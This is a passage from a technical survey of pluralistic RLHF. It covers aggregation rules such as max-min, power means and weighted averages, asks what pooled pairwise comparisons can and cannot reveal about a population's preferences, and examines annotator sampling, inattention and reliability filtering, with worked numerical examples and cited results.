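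| Mathematics | 20 percent | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.415 |

Sharing helped the minority most when it had little data. In mathematics, separate models did better once the minority supplied 15 percent of the data, perhaps because it then had enough for a model of its own. The headline 20-point gain in win rate comes from the 5 percent case. MaxMin-RLHF did worse at 5 percent than at 1 percent, which suggests that results varied considerably between training runs.

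In a third test, on dialogue, the majority was the worst-off group. With a 1 percent minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329, so it did worse by the max-min rule.

### Keeping several policies

A developer who cannot settle on one rule can prepare several policies and choose between them later. Kim and colleagues build a portfolio, a small set of policies that, for every value of p from −∞ to 1, includes one that scores close to the best possible. In the three-group example, Y alone always reaches at least 75 percent of the best score, and Y and Z together reach 90 percent. Keeping X and Z, the two extremes, is worse than keeping Y alone, because they reach only 65 percent for some values of p.

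Their algorithm starts with a very negative p and finds the best policy for it. It then searches for a higher p up to which this policy remains good enough, finds the best policy for that p, and repeats until it reaches p = 1. The search is manageable because a power mean never falls as p rises. If a policy's score at the lower end of an interval is at least 90 percent of the best possible score at the upper end, the policy also achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible score at every p in between.

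The number of policies needed grows at most in proportion to log κ / log(1/a), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest and a is the required fraction of the best score. This bound does not depend on the number of groups. In tests on disaster relief, a health programme in India and a simulated taxi, portfolios of three policies reached 94 to 98 percent of the best score at the value of p where they performed worst.

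Finding a portfolio can take many more optimisations than the portfolio has policies. In the disaster-relief task, a four-policy portfolio that reached 99.8 percent needed 43 optimisations, while another method reached 92 percent with four optimisations. Each optimisation took little computation because the experiments chose from policies trained in advance. Kim and colleagues did not test portfolios on language models, where each optimisation could require a new training run. Shapira and colleagues describe a way to reduce this computation by breaking a non-linear rule into a series of weighted averages and combining policies already trained for the separate objectives.

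Even with a portfolio, someone has to pick a policy for everybody. The health programme can't avoid this because it can make only a limited number of calls each week, but a chatbot can give different people different answers. Freedman describes three aims from earlier work: covering the range of reasonable views, letting users steer the system, and matching the population's distribution of views. These correspond roughly to showing several answers, letting each user choose a policy, and sampling by weight.

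The approaches differ most for someone whose view is missing from the set. Suppose such a person values X at 1, Y at 2 and Z at 6.

| Approach | Value to the person left out |
|---|---|
| Weighted average | 1, from X |
| Geometric mean | 2, from Y |
| Max-min rule | 6, from Z, but only by luck |
| Portfolio | 1, 2 or 6, depending on somebody else's choice |
| Sampling 60/30/10 | 1.8 on average |
| Showing an answer from each policy, or letting the user choose | Up to 6, if the person recognises the best option |

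The max-min rule guarantees this person nothing, because it takes the minimum only over the groups in the set. If the person had valued Z at 0, the rule would still have chosen it. Showing several answers or giving users a choice offers more protection, though both take effort and neither helps if all the policies are bad for the person. Even then, users can notice that nothing suits them and say so, which would give the developer a reason to extend the set.

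### One unusual reward function

The max-min rule protects minorities by letting a single reward function determine the outcome. In the three-group example, the small group has the lowest value, or ties for it, under every policy, so the rule ranks policies by that group's reward function alone, and would do so even if that function had a weight of 0.001 percent.

This is dangerous if the function represents nobody, which can happen in a pairwise-calibrated set. The small group ranks the policies Z, Y, X, the reverse of the large group's order. Pruning outliers could therefore remove the small group's function whether it is an error or describes a real tenth of the population.

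| Rule | Choice with the small group's function | Choice without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | X | X |
| Geometric mean | Y | X |
| Max-min | Z | Y |

If the group is real, pruning its reward function reduces the group's value from 4 to 3 under the max-min rule and from 3 to 1 under the geometric mean. If the function is an error, keeping it under the max-min rule makes everyone else lose 3 points and benefits no one.

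No rule that uses only the values and weights can avoid both mistakes. These numbers are the same whether the function describes real people or a training error, so the rule must make the same choice in both cases. A developer using max-min should choose Z if the people are real and Y if the function is an error. Pruning has the same problem, because the function's distance from the others is also the same in both cases. The weighted average chooses X either way, but only because it accepts the small group's loss if the group exists. A power mean between max-min and the weighted average limits the harm from one mistake but increases the harm from the other.

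Even a real group's function can be misleading if people exaggerate. If the middle group could make all its values look ten times smaller, it would appear to be the worst off, and the max-min rule would choose its favourite, Y. Park and colleagues propose charging annotators a cost designed to make honest answers their best strategy. This addresses false reports from real people, but the set may still include functions that don't represent any real group.

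To learn whom the function represents, the developer therefore needs evidence from outside the set, such as several choices by one person who consistently prefers Z to Y and Y to X.

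## What pooled comparisons can and cannot reveal

Suppose the company asks many people to compare three replies, a, b and c. In population one, half the people rank them a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a. In population two, half rank them b, a, c and half rank them c, a, b. In each population, the two rankings are the reverse of each other, so every pairwise vote splits 50-50.

Suppose also that everyone values their favourite reply at 10, their middle one at 7 and their last one at 0.

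| Reply | Population one: value to each half | Population one: worst-off half gets | Population two: value to each half | Population two: worst-off half gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 and 0 | 0 | 7 and 7 | 7 |
| b | 7 and 7 | 7 | 10 and 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 and 10 | 0 | 0 and 10 | 0 |

In population one, b is nobody's last choice, and the max-min rule picks it. In population two, half the people rank b last, and the rule picks a. With these values, choosing the option with the highest average also picks b in population one and a in population two, by 7 to 5. A developer who has only the votes can't tell which population produced them, no matter how many votes there are.

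A set of rankings can also fit the pooled comparisons perfectly without describing the people who made them. A set containing the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a, with equal weights, has a pairwise calibration error of zero for both populations, yet it describes nobody in population two. Given a pool of all six possible rankings, POPL would select each about equally often for either population, so its selections would include the real groups' rankings without showing which two of the six they are.

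### How many populations fit the same votes

If each ranking is exactly as common as its reverse, every pairwise vote splits 50-50. With three options, this is the only way all the votes can split evenly. The share of people who rank b second, as the compromise, could therefore be anything from 0 to 100 percent when the votes are even.

The problem also arises when there are clear majorities. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two populations. In the first, a third of the people hold each of the rankings a > b > c, b > a > c and c > a > b. In the second, two thirds hold a > b > c and one third hold c > b > a. In both, a beats b, a beats c and b beats c by two to one. But b is the favourite of a third of the people in the first population and of nobody in the second.

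The gap grows quickly with the number of options, m. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairwise votes but m! possible rankings. Because the rankings' shares sum to 1, there are m! − 1 shares to determine.

| Options | Pairwise votes | Shares to determine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 23 |
| 5 | 10 | 119 |
| 10 | 45 | 3,628,799 |

In general, the distribution of preferences is not identifiable from pooled comparisons. An exception is when everybody agrees on every pair, which makes the ranking clear. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and look for any calibrated set of reward functions instead of trying to recover the true groups. This identifiability problem is separate from their NP-hardness result, because unlimited computing power would not remove it.

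### Assumptions that restore an answer

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives a unique answer because the model treats everyone as sharing one reward function and all disagreement as noise. The votes can partly test this assumption. Under the model, the log-odds of a over c must equal the log-odds of a over b plus the log-odds of b over c, so votes that violate this equation would rule the model out. But 50-50 votes have log-odds of zero, so populations one and two both satisfy the equation exactly, and the fitted model would give all three options equal reward, as if these deeply divided populations were indifferent.

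Another assumption is that the options lie on a line, for example from the shortest reply to the longest. Each person has a favourite length and likes replies less the further they are from it in either direction, a pattern that economists call single-peaked preferences. Nobody can then rank the medium reply last, so the 50-50 votes imply population one if that reply is b and population two if it is a. With a longer list, votes between adjacent replies reveal what share of people favour each one, because the people who prefer the shortest reply to the next shortest are those whose favourite is the shortest, and so on along the line.

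Pooled comparisons can also show that this assumption is false. If nobody ranks b last, nobody prefers both a and c to b, so the share who prefer a to b and the share who prefer c to b can add up to at most 100 percent. In the example, the corresponding shares add up to exactly 100 percent whichever reply is in the middle, so the test doesn't rule out any of them as the middle reply. A developer can measure the length of a reply, but would need other evidence that people judge by length.

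Assuming a small number of groups doesn't help here, since both populations have two. An exact model of the noise in people's choices might help. With two Bradley-Terry groups, five options give ten pairwise votes and nine unknowns (four reward differences for each group and one group's share). A unique answer is therefore possible in principle, but it would depend on the logistic curve being exactly right, and a different curve could lead to different groups.

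### Limits on each option's support

Another approach is to consider every set of preferences consistent with the votes. Kim, Zhang and colleagues group people by their first choice and ask how large each group could be. Anyone who ranks an option first also prefers it to every rival, so the option's first-choice share can't exceed its lowest vote share against any rival. They call this limit u.

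One proposed policy selects each option with a probability proportional to that option's limit. The table shows this policy for the example with two-to-one majorities.

| Option | Limit u | Possible first-choice share | Probability under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2/3 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 |
| b | 1/3 | 0 to 1/3 | 1/4 |
| c | 1/3 | 0 to 1/3 | 1/4 |

Each first-choice group gets at least its proportional share divided by the sum of the limits. Here the limits add up to 4/3, so each group gets at least 75 percent of its proportional share. The developer can calculate this guarantee from the votes without knowing the true shares.

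In this example the limits describe the possible shares exactly. With more options, they can allow combinations of shares that no population of people with strict rankings could produce. The limits are always exact if each group's votes on the options below its favourite can follow any pattern, even a circular one.

No method that uses only pooled comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share when there are M options. The proof uses votes that split 50-50 on every pair of options. Any policy gives at least one option a probability of 1/M or less. The votes are consistent with half the people ranking that option first and the other half ranking it last. The half who rank it first then get at most 1/M, which is 2/M of their proportional share of ½.

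The proposed policy always reaches this level. The limits of any two options add up to at most 1, because each limit is no larger than that option's share when the two are compared. All M limits therefore add up to at most M/2, and the guarantee is at least 2/M. That is 67 percent with three options but 2 percent with 100. It therefore means little for a chatbot that can give a huge number of answers, unless the developer first groups the answers into a few types.

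The policy also limits what a group can gain by lying. In an example from the paper, 30 percent of people rank the options a, b, c, 45 percent rank them b, a, c and 25 percent rank them c, a, b. Borda count picks a. If the 45 percent falsely claim to prefer c to a, Borda count picks b, so RLHF without a penalty goes from never producing b to always producing it. Under the proposed policy, the same lie raises b's probability from 36 to 45 percent, the group's true share.

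Kim, Zhang and colleagues compared the proposed policy with RLHF on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often a random person preferred the policy's choice to a random film, and what fraction of its proportional share the worst-represented group received. RLHF scored 78 percent on the first measure and zero on the second. The proposed policy scored 60 percent and 0.49, above its worst-case guarantee of 0.10. They prove that no rule can always choose an option that beats every other by majority and also give each group a positive fraction of its share. A parameter β lets the developer move from proportional choice towards majority choice.

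The results for language models are weaker. When a three-billion-parameter model learned the preferences of 1,000 simulated people among ten colours, the worst-represented group received only 0.09 of its share. Naming a colour at random would guarantee every group at least 0.10, because no group's share can exceed 1. The trained model evidently did not reproduce the policy the theory describes. In tests on ordinary prompts, with two sets of groups, the fractions were 0.14 and 0.50, compared with 0.13 and 0.38 for direct preference optimisation. These figures are noisy because GPT-4.1 had to judge which group each answer suited.

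The policy gives no extra weight to compromises, and neither does sampling from the groups' favourites. When every pairwise vote splits 50-50, the policy chooses a, b and c with probability one third each, whether b is everyone's second choice or the last choice of half the population.

### Why the average is a natural target

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study the case where a developer must give everyone the same policy. They divide people into types, each with its own reward function and Bradley-Terry noise, and ask which ways of combining the reward functions give a definite answer.

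Shirali and colleagues require the combined score to rank responses the same way for every set of reward functions that fits people's choices. The max-min rule and Nash welfare both fail this test because choices do not fix the zero point of each type's rewards. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards (plus a constant) passes. They weight each type by its share of the population because they argue that counting people unequally needs a special justification.

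This argument concerns what choices can determine, not what is fair. If the developer had a meaningful zero for each person, perhaps from grades like the anchors used for variance-aware reward models, other rules could also give a definite answer. The average still depends on the scale of each reward function, which the model estimates from how consistently people choose. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

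Shirali and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons cannot in general reveal which response has the higher average reward, even with only two responses and two types. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| | Polarised population | Mild population |
|---|---|---|
| How often 60 percent of people choose a | 90 percent | 64 percent |
| How often the other 40 percent choose a | 1 percent | 40 percent |
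| Pooled vote for a | 54.4 percent | 54.4 percent |
| Average reward of a minus that of b | −0.52 | 0.18 |
| Chance that a person gives the same answer twice | 88 percent | 53 percent |

The pooled votes are identical, but the option with the higher average reward is b in the polarised population and a in the mild one. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would estimate the reward difference at 0.18 in both cases. The last row shows the information that pooling discards. If each person judged the pair twice, independently, the developer could easily tell the two populations apart.

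### Two answers from the same person

Linked answers also let the developer distinguish population one from population two. Everyone who prefers a to b also prefers b to c in population one, but prefers c to b in population two. The developer needs only a record that the same person made both judgments, not names or demographic data.

With three options and consistent people, two comparisons from each person are enough to determine the whole distribution of rankings. Someone who prefers a to b and b to c must hold the ranking a, b, c, and the other five rankings can be identified in the same way. With four options, two answers per person are not enough, because the six single votes and 15 pairs of votes from the same person supply only 21 figures, and there are 23 shares to determine.

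Shirali and colleagues use linked answers for a more modest purpose, which is to estimate how much people differ on each pair. They train a model to predict the joint result of two comparisons by the same person, then apply it to the same comparison twice. This gives J₁, the chance that the person would choose b both times, and J₂, the chance that the person would choose b and then a. Their sum is the ordinary chance of choosing b, so

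J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²

is the variance between people in that chance. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve turns it into an approximate variance V of the reward difference. Direct preference optimisation can then replace its usual prediction σ(h), where h is the average reward difference implied by the policy, with

σ(h) + ½ σ″(h) V.

Here σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. The added term is needed because a few people with very strong preferences move the average reward much more than they move the vote.

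The correction works best when people differ moderately. In the mild population it gives a difference of 0.19, close to the true 0.18. In the polarised one it gives −1.33, which correctly favours b but greatly overstates the true difference of −0.52. A training run that starts from zero could settle on the wrong side of it, because small positive values of h initially improve the fit.

In a synthetic test by Shirali and colleagues, three types of annotator preferred responses at different points on a circle. Ordinary direct preference optimisation favoured the middle position, although the two outer positions had the highest average reward. The corrected version favoured the outer positions, and it came closer to the best policy when the researchers made the correction stronger than the formula implies. The method also needs the joint model to predict repeated judgments accurately, but real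 annotators who see the same pair twice may remember their first answer.

### Panels with a member of every type

A developer who knows the types can do better by having one person of each type judge every pair. Shirali and colleagues found a training rule for this setup that is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data it would reach the policy with the highest average reward. The rule keeps only the pairs on which all the judges agree.

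This follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, in which each type's odds of choosing a over b are e^d, where d is the type's reward difference. The odds that a unanimous panel chooses a rather than b are the product of the odds for all the types. Multiplying powers of e adds their exponents, so the panel's odds depend only on the sum of the reward differences, and therefore on their average.

For example, suppose that two types choose a 90 percent of the time and a third, equally common type chooses it 1 percent of the time. About 60 percent of individual votes favour a. A panel with one member of each type unanimously chooses a 0.81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01) and b 0.99 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99). Unanimous panels therefore favour b by 55 to 45, in line with its higher average reward. But the rule discards more than 98 percent of the data, because panels are so rarely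 unanimous.

Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for methods that, like direct preference optimisation, have no separate reward model. With more than three types, every consistent rule must discard all the comparisons on which the panel disagrees. The theorem covers rules that depend on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities given by the policy and the original model. Developers using such rules must therefore choose between consistency and efficient use of the data. The rule also depends on noise in people's answers. Without it, two types with opposite preferences would never agree, and the rule would discard every comparison between their favourites.

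In a test with Llama-3-8B, three simulated annotator types each preferred a different text length: long, short or medium. The unanimity rule raised the trained policy's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4 to 71.7 percent, and a reward model's agreement from 89.6 to 93.9 percent. However, Shirali and colleagues redrew the three types' answers to each pair until they agreed, so no pair was discarded. The comparison does not account for these extra answers, which are the method's main burden.

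Training a separate reward model for each type avoids the conflict. The developer can average the models' rewards, relabel the comparisons using that average, and then train the policy directly. This uses all the data and is still consistent, but it requires training and storing several models and knowing each person's type.

### Choices among three options

Richer questions can help even when nobody records who answered. Suppose people pick the best of a, b and c. Half of each population chooses c, and the other half chooses a in population one and b in population two.

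Together with the pairwise votes, the three-way choices give the share of every ranking of three options. The people who prefer b to c put a either above b or below it. If they put a below b, then b is their favourite of the three. It follows that

share ranking a, b, c = share preferring b to c − share choosing b from all three.

For population one this gives ½ − 0 = ½, which is correct.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any number of options with a correlated probit model, in which the rewards that a randomly chosen person gives to all the options follow a joint normal distribution. The model therefore includes the covariances that DPL's separate distributions leave out.

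Pairwise votes provably cannot determine the covariances when there are three or more options. If all the means are equal, every vote splits 50-50 whatever the covariances are. For other means, counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With three options, the model has four unknowns once the overall level and scale are fixed, but pairwise votes supply only three figures. The shares of the six possible rankings supply five independent figures.

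Three-way choices determine the means and covariances, apart from the common level and scale. For a longer list, the method solves each set of three options separately, then uses the pairs the sets share to put the results on one scale. The proof requires that the rewards are jointly normal and vary in every direction except a common shift. To estimate the means and covariances from limited data, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also assume that every ranking of any three options has at least some minimum probability γ.

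The number of answers needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options, which is provably close to the best possible. But the bound on that number also contains the factor γ^−24. If the rarest ranking has a probability of 10 percent, that factor is 10^24, so the bound can't be used to estimate how many answers a real project would need.

In their experiments, a model used a person's ranking of four options to predict which of two others the person would prefer. The table gives median accuracy.

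| Data | No correlations | Correlated model, pairwise choices | Correlated model, three-way choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, equal means and strong correlations | 50 percent | 50 percent | 79 percent |
| Sushi rankings | 66 percent | 65 percent | 68 percent |
| Jokes | 61 percent | 59 percent | 61 percent |
| MovieLens, films with at least 10,000 ratings | 61 percent | 59 percent | 61 percent |

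The results on synthetic data illustrate the theorem. On real data, three-way choices improved the correlated model, but that model still did little or no better than one without correlations. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to large differences in the options' average popularity, which make many choices easy to predict without knowing anything about the person choosing.

Correlations mattered more for choosing a two-item sushi menu that maximised the expected value of a person's favourite item on it. The model without correlations picked two kinds of tuna. The model trained on three-way choices paired tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion and appeals to people who care less for tuna, and more people found their favourite on that menu. A representative set needs this kind of variety, but a single normal distribution describes sharply separate groups poorly. A distinct group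 making up 1 percent of people would barely change the covariances and would not appear as a group.

Three-way choices still leave each person's zero point unknown. The developer could learn that b is nobody's last choice in population one, but not who values their second choice least.

### Longer records

Two noisy answers per person show how much people vary, but not which groups they form. Suppose there are two groups and one pair of responses, a and b. The three unknowns are one group's share and each group's chance of choosing a. One answer per person gives one figure, the pooled vote, and a second answer adds another. A third independent answer adds the last figure needed, and by a standard result, three answers are enough to identify two groups whose chances differ.

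*TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) proves a similar result for records of behaviour. Its method infers reward functions from sequences of actions that aren't labelled by group. It gives each sequence a temperature, which measures how randomly the actions depart from the best ones. Each of K reward functions can occur with each of H temperatures, so the model can separate people with different goals from people who pursue the same goal less carefully.

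The records identify the reward functions, the temperatures and the share of each combination if each record contains at least

2KH|S| − 1

actions, where |S| is the number of possible states. This length is sufficient but may not be necessary. With two reward functions, two temperatures and a grid of 80 squares, it comes to 639 actions.

Several other conditions apply:

- The environment is known, and every state can be reached from every other.
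- Each reward function is a weighted sum of known features, with its level and scale fixed in advance.
- The person or animal plans according to the assumed model of choice, with the same reward function and temperature throughout the record.

A developer can test how well the fitted model predicts new records, but good predictions don't prove that the assumed link between goals and actions is right. If a person's goals change partway through a record, the method has no single group to assign that person to.

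In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, adding more records of only ten actions each improved the estimated reward functions but barely helped to assign individual records to the right group. Longer records improved both. They then applied the method to 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks, where four reward functions and three temperatures scored best on a standard criterion for choosing between models. Nobody knows the storks' true goals, so the researchers could check whether the method recovers the right groups only in the simulations.

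## Whether the data and the tests speak for the population

A method that recovers every group in its data can still miss groups in the population. Developers decide whom to recruit, which responses those people see and how many people judge each pair, and each decision affects which reward functions the method can infer.

### Who answers, and what they see

Outsiders can rarely check whose preferences shaped a commercial system. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis finding that developers of major language models almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that many preference judgments come from very few annotators, some of whom work for the developer.

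Public datasets are easier to compare. The figures below come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), except the last row, which is an added calculation that assumes random recruitment.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
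| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Links each answer to a person | no | yes | yes |
| Expected annotators from a group of 1 percent | 1 | 15 | 36 |

With 115 annotators, a group that makes up 1 percent of the population has a 31 percent chance of having nobody in the data. If only one member is included, that person's quirks are impossible to separate from the group's values.

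In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models in live conversations. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the organisers recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and used quotas for age, gender and ethnicity in Britain and the United States. Meta's Community Alignment covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of its comparisons are not in English.

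A very large dataset can still contain little information about a small group. In HUMAINE, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compared language models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analysed the HUMAINE votes on 15 of the models and counted 14,266 from one ethnic group but 1,392 from another. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, so the smaller group averages about 13 votes per pair. With so few votes, the estimated share of the group that prefers one model to the other has a typical error of up to 14 percentage points.

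Demographic quotas also don't guarantee that a sample includes every group of people who would rank the options the same way. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) notes that demographic factors predicted disagreement in DICES, a dataset of safety ratings. But in its own study of mental-health experts, the disagreements came from different professional frameworks and norms, which a quota for age or ethnicity would not have balanced.

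The choice of responses to compare matters as much as the choice of people. If both replies to a grieving user are secular, nobody can express a preference for a religious one. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person chose among four replies to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers had selected three of the four to express opposing values or a balance between them. The values ranged from traditional to secular, and from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression.

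People in every country differed widely, but 21 language models answering in English almost always gave secular, self-expressive replies. The range of these replies covered only 41 percent of the people's scores. When a model produced four replies in the usual way, at least one of them was traditional only 15 percent of the time on average. Asking one model to write four replies with diverse values raised this to 60 percent.

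Zhang and colleagues then had a GPT-4o-based judge relabel PRISM's comparisons according to a single value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on the original replies barely moved towards that value. Models fine-tuned on replies from the request for diverse values beat the original model in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. The same judge chose the labels and scored the results for both kinds of replies, so its double role does not explain the difference. Likewise, a method for building a representative set cannot recover a reward function from comparisons that never involve what that function rewards.

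In the survey, people's scores formed a single peak around the balanced replies rather than separate clusters. If values are spread out like this, the number of reward functions in a set reflects how much detail the developer wants, not how many groups exist. However, some people near the middle may have had no settled view, since someone who chose at random would also score there.

### What four votes can show

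Suppose 70 percent of a population prefers response a to response b. Among random samples of four annotators, 24 percent will be unanimous for a, 41 percent will split three to one for a, 26 percent will tie, and 8 percent will favour b. The table shows how more annotators would help.

| Annotators per pair | Typical error in the share | Chance that all agree | Chance of a majority for a | Chance of a tie |
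|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 points | 100 percent | 70 percent | none |
| 4 | 23 points | 25 percent | 65 percent | 26 percent |
| 10 | 14 points | 3 percent | 85 percent | 10 percent |
| 20 | 10 points | 0.1 percent | 95 percent | 3 percent |

When the population splits 70 to 30 between two responses, four annotators will all agree about a quarter of the time. Four votes also give only a rough estimate of the population's split. If every possible split was equally likely beforehand, a vote of three to one leaves a 90 percent chance that between 34 and 92 percent of the population prefers the winning response.

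A model can average out some of this error by learning from many similar pairs, but one vote per pair doesn't show whether people disagree or whether they share a preference that depends on the prompt. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with a religious and a secular reply, and 700 votes go to the secular reply. Perhaps 70 percent of people always prefer the secular reply and the rest always prefer the religious one, or perhaps everyone prefers the secular reply for the same 700 prompts and the religious one for the other 300. A second annotator on each pair would distinguish these cases, because two people would disagree on about 42 percent of the pairs in the first case and on none in the second.

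Reducing the votes to a majority label discards this evidence, even when a developer has paid to collect it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites a finding that training on such labels rewards a model as much for a decisive choice when annotators were split as when they mostly agreed.

Estimates of how many annotators are needed vary with the purpose. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that estimates of polarisation improved little beyond 20 annotators per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) used simulations to study how many are needed to test reliably for differences in performance. When the simulations included each annotator's habits across items, the best number rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. The same people judge many items, so their habits do not average out as independent errors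 would.

A cheaper plan is to collect more votes on divisive items, as *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests. Its models predicted the amount of disagreement moderately well from the item alone, but they often underestimated disagreement on items where people took opposite sides. Relying on them could therefore leave the most divisive questions with too few votes.

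### Disagreement without opposing values

Some disagreements have little to do with ethics or politics. *Diverging Preferences* examined pairs of responses that divided annotators and found that they often differed over length, format, personal taste and refusals. These differences can still reflect real preferences, and a representative set of reward functions might reasonably include them.

Other answers may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research to describe several such cases. Annotators may have no opinion but answer because the task requires it, or form a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They may also misread the task or interpret its terms differently. For example, "helpful" may mean informative to one person and comforting to another.

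Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated very similar items more than once. In PRISM, 20 percent of such pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36 percent did. One person in PRISM scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another, in PluriHarms, rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a differently worded version at 0.

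The PRISM figures need care because participants rated several replies at a time, so the same greeting might score 10 beside better replies and 100 beside worse ones without the participant changing their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56 percent of their own pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 20 percent unless a few very consistent people supplied most of the pairs.

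Inattention creates a further problem, which more votes cannot solve. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds two quantities to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds of choosing a over b = η + β (r(a) − r(b)).

Here β measures how much attention people give to the difference in reward, and η is a default, such as a tendency to choose the first or longer reply. Both can vary from pair to pair. Xing proves that comparisons alone generally cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. The next table gives examples with invented numbers, all of which predict that 60 percent of people choose a.

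| Explanation | Reward of a minus reward of b | Attention β | Default η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight preference for a, full attention | 0.41 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong preference for a, little attention | 4.05 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Preference for b, but a comes first | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |

A 50-50 vote has the same ambiguity. The replies may be equally good, or one may contain a serious mistake that few people notice.

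Uneven attention can reverse a ranking on which everyone agrees. In an example from Xing, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. People can easily see that B is better than C, but the other differences are hard to notice. Suppose, for example, that A gets 60 percent of the vote against both B and C, while B gets 88 percent against C. B then averages 64 percent and A averages 60, so the fitted reward function ranks B first. This is the same Borda effect, but here everyone has the same values. A pairwise-calibrated set would have to give 40 percent of its weight to functions that rank B above A, although nobody would rank them that way after careful thought.

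Xing also tested whether a single reward could explain votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous language models. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, violations of the Bradley-Terry rule that log-odds must add up accounted for 4.2 percent of the variation, versus 2.5 percent expected by chance. The excess was significant (p = 0.008), though weaker when ties counted as half a win. But the votes pool many people and prompts, so either uneven attention or real disagreement could have caused the excess.

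Response times may help tell the cases apart. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The choice itself contained almost no information about the size of the difference. If the same held for choices between chatbot replies, quick answers on both sides of an even split would suggest real disagreement, but people may not judge values as they judge angles.

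### When dissent looks like error

A developer who removes careless answers may also remove a minority's views. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

Filtering for consistency may have improved the data, or it may have excluded people with a more permissive view. If someone rates every prompt between 90 and 100, their ratings can never differ by 15 points, but the ratings of someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. The measure of consistency may therefore favour people who rate every prompt as very harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, and they leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

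Several methods estimate each worker's reliability from the comparisons themselves. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, assume that all workers share one reward function and give worker s a reliability βₛ between −1 and 1. The chance that the worker prefers a to b is

σ(βₛ (r(a) − r(b))).

A reliability of 1 means that a worker is reliable, 0 that they choose at random, and −1 that they reverse the correct answers. An expectation-maximisation algorithm estimates the rewards and reliabilities together. On 250,249 judgments of which face was older, it ordered 79.2 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0 percent for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The advantage grew when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, who made up as much as 44 percent of all workers.

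Age has a correct answer, so dissent in this test was error, but dissent about preferences need not be. Suppose a low-income student agrees with the majority about correct deadlines but disagrees about aid information, and makes equal numbers of comparisons of each kind. If the reward differences are equally large, the best estimate of the student's reliability is zero. The program would then treat a student with clear and stable views as if they chose at random, and ignore all their answers.

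A student who compared only the two kinds of content would fare worse. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) reverses the answers of people who consistently oppose the learned reward. This can recover useful information from saboteurs, and in synthetic tests the method found the right direction in about 99 percent of cases where reliable experts were in the majority. But suppose that 80 percent of annotators choose other content nine times in ten, and the other 20 percent, who are low-income students, choose aid information nine times in ten. Other content then gets 74 percent of the pooled vote. If the program reverses the low-income students' answers, their votes for aid information count as votes for other content. The share for other content rises to 90 percent, and the fitted reward difference rises from 1.05 to 2.20.

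Agreement with the majority is not enough to distinguish dissent from error. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating a few items, changing their wording and varying their order. The next table adds questions with a known answer, such as the two deadlines, and gives the expected results of each check.

| Annotator | Same pair again | Same pair in reverse order | Known answer |
|---|---|---|---|
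| Chooses at random | often changes | often changes | half right |
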